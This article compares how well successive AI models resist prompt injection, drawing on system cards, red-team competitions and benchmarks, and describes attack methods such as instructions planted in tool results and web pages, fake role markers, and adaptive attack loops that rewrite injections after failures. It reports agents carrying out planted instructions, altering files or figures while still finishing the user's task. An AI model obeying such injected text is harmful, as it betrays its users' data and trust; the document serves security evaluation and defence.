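OpenAI publishes its scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For several releases it used two sets of known attacks, which plant instructions in tool results to override what the system, developer or user asked for. One set targets connectors, which link the model to outside services. The other targets web search and function calling, with stronger attacks in much the same format. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where 100% means that the model resisted every attack:

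| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (flagship) | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 99.9% | 89.7% |

No flagship did worse than the one before it, but the size of the improvement depended on the test. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on connectors fell from 35.1% to 2.9%. On the stronger attacks it fell only from 57.7% to 43.2%, so the connector scores alone might have given the impression that GPT-5.2 had nearly solved the problem.

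By September 2026, OpenAI considered both tests saturated and left them out of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It now uses attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections, so the new scores don't continue the old series.

Three other results compare GPT-5.6 Sol with the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The first uses GPT-Red's indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the success rate of these attacks against Sol, and OpenAI gives Astra's score. The second comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, and uses 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier in the year. The third comes from *FrontierBreach*, in which the security company PromptArmor tested agents doing office work.

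| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Successful attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts (estimated) | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |
| FrontierBreach | Test cases in which the attack succeeded | 33.3% | 7.6% | 4-fold |

Astra does much better on all three tests, but the gain is far larger on OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra. The number of attempts doesn't seem to explain the difference. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, its figures would imply per-attempt rates of about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a 3.5-fold reduction. The outside tests are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an attacker it hasn't trained against. Even Gray Swan's result may slightly overstate the model's robustness, because Gray Swan tested Astra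 with its safeguards on.

### Anthropic's changing tests

Anthropic's progress is harder to follow because the tests have changed more. At least three different sets of attacks have appeared under Gray Swan's name: one for Claude Opus 4.5, the 1,130 attacks for Claude Opus 5, and the 1,810 for Astra. Opus 5's 2.0% within fifteen tries is not directly comparable to Astra's 8.5% because the two models faced different attacks.

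Anthropic's browser test compares several models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports the results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. VentureBeat describes this as a fall with each generation. But Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are also different tiers of model, and Mythos Preview appeared before Opus 4.8, so the figures fit a trend with tier at least as well as one with release date.

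The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and with reasoning also turned off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Opus 5 later scored 0% in 129 browser scenarios, which would be a large improvement over Opus 4.8 without safeguards but no improvement over Opus 4.8 with safeguards on and reasoning off. Safeguards helped less when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

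Comparing releases within one tier is fairer. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. That benchmark can support the claim if both models were tested on it, but it can't extend the trend back to earlier Sonnets.

### One test for many developers

PromptArmor ran 22 models on the same test, which avoids some of these problems. It took realistic professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker might want to steal data or install ransomware. The table pairs models from the same developer, with the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded and PromptArmor's margin of error:

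| Earlier model | Rate | Later model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% ± 5.9 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| Inkling | 39.0% ± 6.9 | Inkling 2 Small | 30.0% ± 6.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.2% ± 6.8 | Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% ± 6.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.0% ± 6.9 | GLM-5.3 | 37.1% ± 6.8 |
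| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |

Six of the seven later models have lower rates. The improvements for Grok, GPT and Gemini are much too large to be due to chance, but those for Inkling, Qwen and GLM could be. Kimi clearly got worse. The two Gemini models are also from different tiers, since Flash is Google's cheaper line and Argon is a frontier model. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 10.0%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model, at 2.4%.

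PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises the high success rates in its test, so those rates may be higher than they would be on a typical sample of injections. This matters less when comparing two releases, unless the attacks happen to work especially well against one of them.

### *INFUSE*: 40 tasks in a terminal

Nguyen and colleagues designed *INFUSE* for agents that work by typing commands into a computer, as coding assistants do, and tested models from several years of releases. A run goes as follows:

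1. The agent receives one of 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug, organising files or writing documentation.
2. The researchers plant one of 56 harmful instructions where the agent is likely to come across it, for example in a file, a file name or the output of a command.
3. The agent issues one command at a time inside an isolated container. It has to stop after 20 to 60 steps, or after spending $1 to $3, depending on the task.
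4. A judge model reads the record and decides whether the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Noticing or quoting the injection doesn't count.
5. A program separately looks for physical evidence, such as a stolen file or an altered credential.

The planted instructions cover five kinds of harm: stealing data, tampering with it, gaining extra privileges, disabling protections, and installing untrustworthy software. The researchers wrote the instructions by hand in advance and didn't adapt them to each model. Each attack suits only some of the tasks. The 19 models completed 26,220 attacked runs without defences. On average, the judge rated 19.6% of attacks as successful, and the program found evidence of success in 15.4%.

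These are the results for the closed models:

| Model | Attack succeeded (judge) | Attack succeeded (program) | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.5% | 9.8% | not measured |
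| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |

Inability probably explains much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate, since the model completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-5, by contrast, often treated planted instructions as genuine prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so many affected users would have seen nothing wrong.

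GPT-5.4 is the natural comparison for GPT-5 because the two completed the same share of tasks. The attack success rate fell by about half as measured by the judge, but by only about a quarter as measured by the program. The program can wrongly count a command that the agent would have run anyway as part of the attack, while the judge missed many hijacks that human annotators caught. GPT-5.4 seems more robust than GPT-5, but it is unclear by how much.

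The same problem affects the comparison between the two Claude Haiku models. The judge's rate fell by more than half from Claude 3 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, while the program's rate barely changed. Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% is unreliable because of the spending limit, and the program still found evidence of the attacker's goal in 11.4% of that model's runs.

Gemini Flash-Lite is the clearest case of a newer release doing worse, although the 2.5 version was not tested on 20 of the attacks. Those attacks tend to succeed more often. Against GPT-4o mini, they worked 46.5% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the full set. But even if including them had raised the attack success rate against 2.5 Flash-Lite by half, it would have reached only about 26%, well below the newer model's 41.9%. Comparing the two Flash models provides little evidence, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed only 94 attacked runs.

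Among open models, size and generation both mattered, but not consistently:

| Models | Attack success rate (judge) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9%, 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27B | 18.7%, 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 32B | 20.9%, 25.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models were more robust than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen2.5 model was less robust. The much smaller Qwen3 4B was more robust than both Qwen2.5 models. Inability can't be the main reason, because it completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack, close to the Qwen2.5 models' 67.5% and 72.5%. Qwen3 is a newer generation, so Alibaba's later training may have mattered more than size. Across the whole benchmark, general capability was only weakly related to robustness.

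All these rates also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own simple setup and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the drop is expected because some of the original successes were probably lucky. But the tools probably account for much of it, and a vendor that changes its tool and its model together could easily mistake an improvement in one for an improvement in the other.

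### Why cheap models break the trend

Several of the worst results for newer models belong to small, cheap ones, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) provides another example. Many applications build prompts from a template with the developer's instructions and a gap for a customer's document. Rashidi filled that gap with text imitating the markers that separate one role's messages from another's, so that the attacker's instruction seemed to come from a higher-ranked source. In one version the attacker tried to make the model drop its task and print a code word, and in the other to make it reveal a secret.

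| Model | Task hijacked | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is a share of 336 trials. GPT-4.1 mini is newer than GPT-4o mini but was as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rashidi concludes that susceptibility depends on the particular model rather than its release date.

However, the test put the entire prompt, including the developer's instructions, into a single user message. Many applications do this, but the models couldn't use the real role labels and had to infer from the text alone whose instructions ranked higher. A model trained to obey the system prompt might do much better when it gets one. The style of the fake markers also mattered. GPT-4o mini followed the hijacking instruction in 15% of trials with one style and 100% with another, so its result in a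 test with only one style would have depended heavily on which style was used.

One reason a new cheap model can do worse than an old one is that it may have become good enough to carry out attacks without becoming much better at rejecting them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 92.5% of *INFUSE*'s ordinary tasks, up from 67.5% for its predecessor, so it could probably complete more of the attacker's tasks too. Early models also failed more often as they grew, and the same pattern may now be appearing in cheap models, though flagships no longer show it.

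Developers may also put less safety training into a cheap model, or set it to reason less before acting. Some of the weakness seems to come from default behaviour, because a warning can remove much of it. When Nguyen and colleagues told agents to follow only the user's task, and repeated this after every command, 3.1 Flash-Lite's attack success rate fell by 68.6 percentage points. They had chosen tasks on which attacks often worked, so the drop would be smaller on ordinary tasks. A model that can follow the rule when reminded presumably has some ability to tell the user's instructions from the attacker's.

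But cheap models don't always do worse. In OpenAI's GPT-Red test, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra 3.32% of the time and against Luna 2.94%, both slightly less often than against Sol, according to TechRepublic. GPT-5-Nano also did much better than GPT-5 on *INFUSE*, and its inability to carry out some injected tasks explains only part of the difference. If we assume it could carry out the same share of injected tasks as of ordinary ones, its corrected rate would be about 13%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.

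Model names can also hide a change of tier. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, but in the GPT-6 family it is a cheaper alternative to Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's October figures, that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used comparable attacks for all three models, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, a drop of about a quarter, while GPT-6 Astra's was 94% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both comparisons fairly describe a new generation, but a customer who upgrades to another model at the same price may get much less improvement than the flagship comparison suggests.

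A score can also rise without a new generation. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini further, which raised its score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user from 0.84 to 0.95.

### Which attacks have faded

An average over many attacks can improve because models have learned to resist the crudest ones. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) sorts 250 attack texts into ten kinds and describes two of the oldest as effectively solved in leading models. One bluntly tells the model to ignore its instructions, and the other assigns it a new persona with no rules. In the study, 24% of the first kind and 12% of the second got past the strictest of three simulated filters, compared with 76% of attacks disguised by encoding the text.

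This is weak evidence about models, because an attack counted as successful if it passed the filter, whether or not any model would have followed it. Wang reports identical success rates for the filter and for leading models on these kinds of attack. The study is more useful for showing which attacks are easy to recognise. The attacks that are easy for filters may well be easy for safety training too, but that needs a test on real models.

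Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, ran such a test in November. They asked five models to produce industrial documents such as chemical safety summaries, inspection reports and customs classifications, and planted instructions either in the source material or at the end of the prompt. These are the attack success rates for the two closed models:

| Aim of the injection | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
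|---|---|---|
| Override the original instructions | 0% | 30% |
| Break the required format | 1% | 46% |
| Leak information | 2% | 40% |
| Falsify a fact | 45% | 100% |
| All attacks, including leaving information out | 10.7% | 55.8% |

Watson and colleagues list Claude 4.6 Sonnet among the models they tested but call the Claude model Sonnet 5 when they discuss the results, so it isn't certain which release these scores are for. They also tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and more than 83% of attacks on those models succeeded overall. Blunt overrides seem to have become less effective against some closed models but not against small, older open ones.

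Falsification probably works better because it contains no obvious conflict. A planted instruction to change a supposedly wrong value looks like an honest correction. Whether some of these cases are failures is debatable, because the user may want the model to follow a correction in the prompt itself. But text in a supplier's document shouldn't be able to change the document's figures without anyone noticing. Claude sometimes handled this well. In one procurement document, it reported an attempt to change a quoted price to one cent and kept the real price of $11,040. In another, it flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but leaked it by repeating it in the warning.

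On *INFUSE*, GPT-5 likewise accepted planted instructions that looked like a normal part of the work. A fixed test made up mostly of blunt overrides would therefore saturate early, and a model with a perfect score could still change the price on an invoice because it read in the document that the old price was a mistake.

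## Comparing models against attackers who adapt

A model that resists every attack on a fixed list may still follow one that someone has rewritten after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their creators' own tests, but attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

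Their automated attacks run in a loop. The attacker proposes several texts, tries them on the target, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning improves the attacking model itself. These are the results for eight of the defences against prompt injection:

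| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan for injections with a separate model | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans for injections with a separate model | 71% |
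| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and looks for tool calls that occur both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. PIGuard held up best against adaptive attacks, but they still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for a standard attack in *AutoDojo*.

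Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search algorithm succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because only one of them had to succeed in each case. Still, a test that uses only automated attackers may miss attacks that people would find.

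Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how difficult that would be. An attack success rate above 90% therefore doesn't make a defence worthless, and they think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The study tested added defences rather than successive models, but it is relevant to new releases because developers also train those on attacks to harden them. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise. In image recognition, the only methods that gave meaningful protection searched for new attacks during training, and they protected only against the kinds of attack they searched for. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is closer to this approach.

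### A month of attacks on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people adapted their attacks to the models. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk and the attacker tried to obtain another patient's records. Some attackers typed into the chat, and others planted text in data that the agent would read.

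About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. On average, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Both averages exceed the overall 3.4%, so they must weight attempts differently from the overall rate. The difference between the two averages is thus more informative than their exact values.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of setting and model, and replayed them on 19 models. These attacks became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. A single query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 queries, most agents had failed in nearly all the settings, including agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

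The 10 to 100 queries were replays of attacks that had already worked on some model, so the low counts apply to an attacker who already has a stock of proven attacks, not to one starting from scratch. During the competition, participants needed about 29 attempts for each success, and many of those successes probably built on earlier ones.

A set of attacks also becomes a less useful test over time. This benchmark is nearly saturated, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic dropped it. The attacks came from people who adapted to the models of early 2025, but replaying them on a later model is a fixed test because nobody is adapting the attacks to that model.

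Among the models of that time, larger and newer ones were not much more robust. According to Zou and colleagues, GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. They also plotted robustness against release date and found only limited progress. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini, a less encouraging result than OpenAI got in its own experiments with reasoning.

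### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, the company that ran this competition, published the results of another in March 2026 (Dziemian et al.). Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The similarity to the previous year's 3.4% means little because the models, settings and definition of success had all changed.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that customers should compare models before choosing one because attack success rates differed sharply, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly related to robustness across the 13 models.

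Within the Claude 4.5 family, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. If the tiers reflect size, larger models were more robust even against people who could adapt. Opus's lead is too large to be luck if the attempts were independent, but many were variations on one another, which makes all the rates less precise than their sample sizes suggest. The gap between Sonnet and Haiku is less certain. Opus 4.5 was also the last of the three to be released, so it may have had better safety training.

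Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a cheaper-tier model, resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, the top model of the previous generation.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of weaknesses, the growth would have slowed. Against Opus 4.5, they kept succeeding about once every 200 attempts. The count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so this rate is compatible with 24 of the 37 scenarios staying unbroken through about 12,000 attempts.

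For some weaker models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL, successful attacks came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and begun to reuse them. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant submitted all 63 successful attacks that used it.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off extra safeguards, and left reasoning off by default. An attacker facing a finished product would usually do worse.

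### When an attack on one model works on another

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others:

| Target | Replayed attacks that worked | Took part in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 53% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | yes |
| Kimi K2 without thinking | 35% | no |
| Kimi K2 with thinking | 30% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | no |
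| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | yes |

Gemini 3 Pro looks almost three times as robust as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test favours it. Participants had developed some of the 2,679 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody had adapted an attack to Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but by a smaller margin. Repeated attacks also succeeded against it in a different Gray Swan test, where The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 63% after 100 attempts.

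For Kimi K2, the bias is in the opposite direction, against the version with thinking. That version took part in the competition, so the set includes attacks that people had adapted to it. It still did better than the version without thinking, so thinking may help by more than the five points in the table. But the two versions are separate releases, and some of the difference may come from other training.

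Attacks mostly transferred from robust models to weak ones, as they had in 2025. The earlier comparison of Qwen3 VL and Opus 4.5 was the extreme case. In less extreme cases, attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time against every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. Dziemian and colleagues think that only attacks that exploit something basic about how models follow instructions get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks work on weak models.

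In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the 2025 competition, Andy Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer to other models. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. A customer who switches from one release to the next may therefore still be vulnerable to some old attacks. If a company uses a second model to check the first, the same text may defeat both.

Attacks developed in private on a weak open model don't easily transfer to a robust closed one. Attackers have to practise on the robust model itself, which gives its developer a chance to notice them.

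Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists no results from a later round between March and mid-August 2026. Further competitions that year supplied the 1,810 attacks used to test GPT-6 Astra, but Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published a comparison of newer models against people who were adapting their attacks to them.

### Revising real injections automatically

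A more recent comparison comes from an automated attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections that a working browser agent had met on real websites, then built a system called BrowseSafe-Adapt to improve them. It works as follows:

1. The agent receives a user's task and a web page with the original injection. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the tools, files and messages it needs.
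2. A fixed check decides whether the attacker's goal was met and, if not, which parts were missing.
3. A language model reads the record of the run and works out why the attack failed.
4. Another model rewrites the injection. It can change the wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.
5. The sandbox returns to its starting state and the agent tries the task again, until the attack succeeds or has had 64 attempts.

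The system also keeps an archive of earlier attempts, grouped by strategy, so that it doesn't use all 64 on small variations of one idea.

Chen and colleagues ran it on seven models with the same 1,024 tasks. Each rate is the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate goals that concern only the agent's answer from goals that require a change in the sandbox, such as an altered file or a sent message:

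| Target | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer goals | State goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
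| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections would have given a misleading ranking. Kimi K2 tied for second place on them but came last once the attacker could adapt. GPT-5.5 was four times as robust as Sonnet 5 against the original injections but about half as robust against the adaptive attacker. Repetition alone can't explain this reversal, because 64 independent tries at the original success rates would have succeeded on about 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5. Revising the attacks made them much more effective against GPT-5.5, while Sonnet 5 resisted both repeated and revised attacks on many tasks.

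Rankings of jailbreak resistance can change in the same way. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that closed models ranked differently when the attacker had several turns instead of one. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo saw jailbreak success against GPT-5.2 rise from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

BrowseSafe-Adapt has access to information about how the agent behaved and what was missing, which someone who plants text on a web page usually lacks. But an attacker can get much of the same information by opening an account with the product and testing attacks there. The test doesn't establish how reliably a successful text would work a second time. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against the more robust Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time.

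The models also fail on some of the same tasks. On 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.7%), the attacker succeeded against all seven models, even though it searched separately for each. Some tasks may make it easier to disguise a planted instruction as part of the job.

### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions

The caterer's limerick described at the start is an example of an answer goal, while forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger is a state goal. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted state goals much better than answer goals, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 did about equally badly on both.

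Kimi K2 could complete more than 90% of the state goals, and GPT-5.5 could presumably complete most of them too, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. Developers may have focused their training on harmful actions, or an unrequested action may be easier to recognise as suspicious than a change in the answer's content. McCauley and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 4, which resisted planted requests for unauthorised actions far more often than planted requests to change an answer's format.

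For an agent that can spend money or delete files, the state column better indicates how much damage an attacker could do. On that measure, Sonnet 5 is about seven times as robust as Haiku 4.5, compared with two and a half times overall. Wrong answers can still cause harm, since a user may act on a false price or medical claim.

Users can't count on noticing a hijacked action, because the agent may still finish the task they gave it. In one version of the test, it did so in 182 of the 194 cases where the attacker changed the state of the sandbox.

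A stricter definition of failure can reverse the ranking of two developers. In a separate experiment with the original injections, Chen and colleagues counted any movement towards the planted instruction, such as adopting its tone, as following it. In another session, they asked each model whether the page contained an injection. Sonnet 5 both recognised the injection and followed it on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Two newer Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so on 15.83% and 12.66%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. The agents had instructions to finish every step without asking for confirmation, which may have encouraged them to follow injections they recognised.

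By this loose standard, the GPT models look safer, but Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-5.5 when the attacker could adapt and had to achieve a complete goal. Sonnet 5 may often follow the harmless parts of an injection but not the rest. Recognising an attack when asked is also a different skill from ignoring one while doing another task.

### What a filter buys

Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, which on a fixed test would look close to a solution. The adaptive attacker fared much better:

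| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

With the detector in place, the attacker reached 69.63% after 16 attempts. It therefore needed more than 16 attempts but fewer than 64 to match the 78.91% it had reached in eight attempts without the detector, or between two and eight times as many. The detector also lowered the user's task completion rate by nearly seven percentage points.

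That delays attackers, and how much the delay helps depends on how they can test. Someone who has to test each version on a live service may give up or attract attention. An attacker who can run the same agent and filter in private needs only some extra time and computing.

### Fail less, fail later or fail differently

A newer model may withstand attacks in some scenarios where older models fail, however long the attacker persists. It may instead fail in all the same scenarios, but after more attempts. Or attackers may do as well as before by changing their methods or goals. Attack success rates measured at a single number of attempts can't distinguish these cases.

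The ideal test would expose successive models from the same tier to the same adaptive attackers over a long period. None of these studies did that. BrowseSafe-Adapt compared models from several developers and tiers but left out the newest flagships. The Arena had only one or two tiers from most developers, and its best generational comparison used replayed attacks.

Anthropic's tests come closer. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, apparently counted per attempt, with 200 attempts at each scenario. That is a fivefold improvement, although Fable is a different tier. But the older Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment in an earlier test. Opus 4.8 may have been less robust, or Anthropic may have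 strengthened its attacker between the tests. The second explanation seems more likely. If it is right, figures from different system cards can't be combined into a trend, even when both tests are adaptive.

TechFeed and The Decoder both report that, on the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate for a single attempt fell by a similar factor, from 0.5% to 0.2%. Opus 5 therefore kept its advantage through 15 attempts, but those attempts drew on a fixed set and can't show what a determined attacker would do next. The same caution applies to the best scores. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, says that after a commissioned test had found a 0.00% attack success rate for Claude Code, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in 2026 an attack on its automatic mode that worked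 80% of the time.

On balance, the best recent models fail less often for a given amount of attacker effort. After 64 revisions, Sonnet 5 still resisted the attacker on more than two thirds of tasks, and on over 90% of those with state goals. It is unknown whether it would resist after 640, so some of this robustness may only be delayed failure. Delay and a change in the kind of failure account for more of GPT-5.5's apparent robustness. It almost never followed the original injections, but the adaptive attacker still got the answer it wanted in four cases out of five.

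A newer model isn't necessarily more robust. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out in July 2026, nine months after Haiku 4.5, another cheap model, but adaptive attackers succeeded on 94% of its tasks, compared with 79% of Haiku's. Haiku had also done better than Flash-Lite against the original injections. Kimi K2 had matched Haiku on those injections, but it did worse than both models when attackers adapted.

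## Separating the effect of capability from the effect of training

Capability and training usually change together between releases, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing one release with the next. One alternative is to compare many models and check whether attacks succeed less often against the more capable ones. Another is to change only the training of a single model.

### Correlations with exam scores

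Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate in their Arena competition with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores (r = −0.31), but a linear relationship accounts for only about 10% of the variation in success rates. The p-value was 0.3, so if capability and robustness were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

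Two other studies found similar results. On *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, the exam that Panfilov and colleagues used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a negative correlation between attack success and GPQA scores, but finds little consistent relationship among individual models.

It is tempting to conclude that capability hardly matters. But 13 models can't support that conclusion either, as a 95% confidence interval for the Arena figure shows. Fisher's method works as follows:

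1. Convert r to a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal: z = ½ × ln((1+r)/(1−r)) = ½ × ln(0.69/1.31) = −0.321.
2. Calculate its standard error, which depends only on the number of models: 1/√(n−3) = 1/√10 = 0.316.
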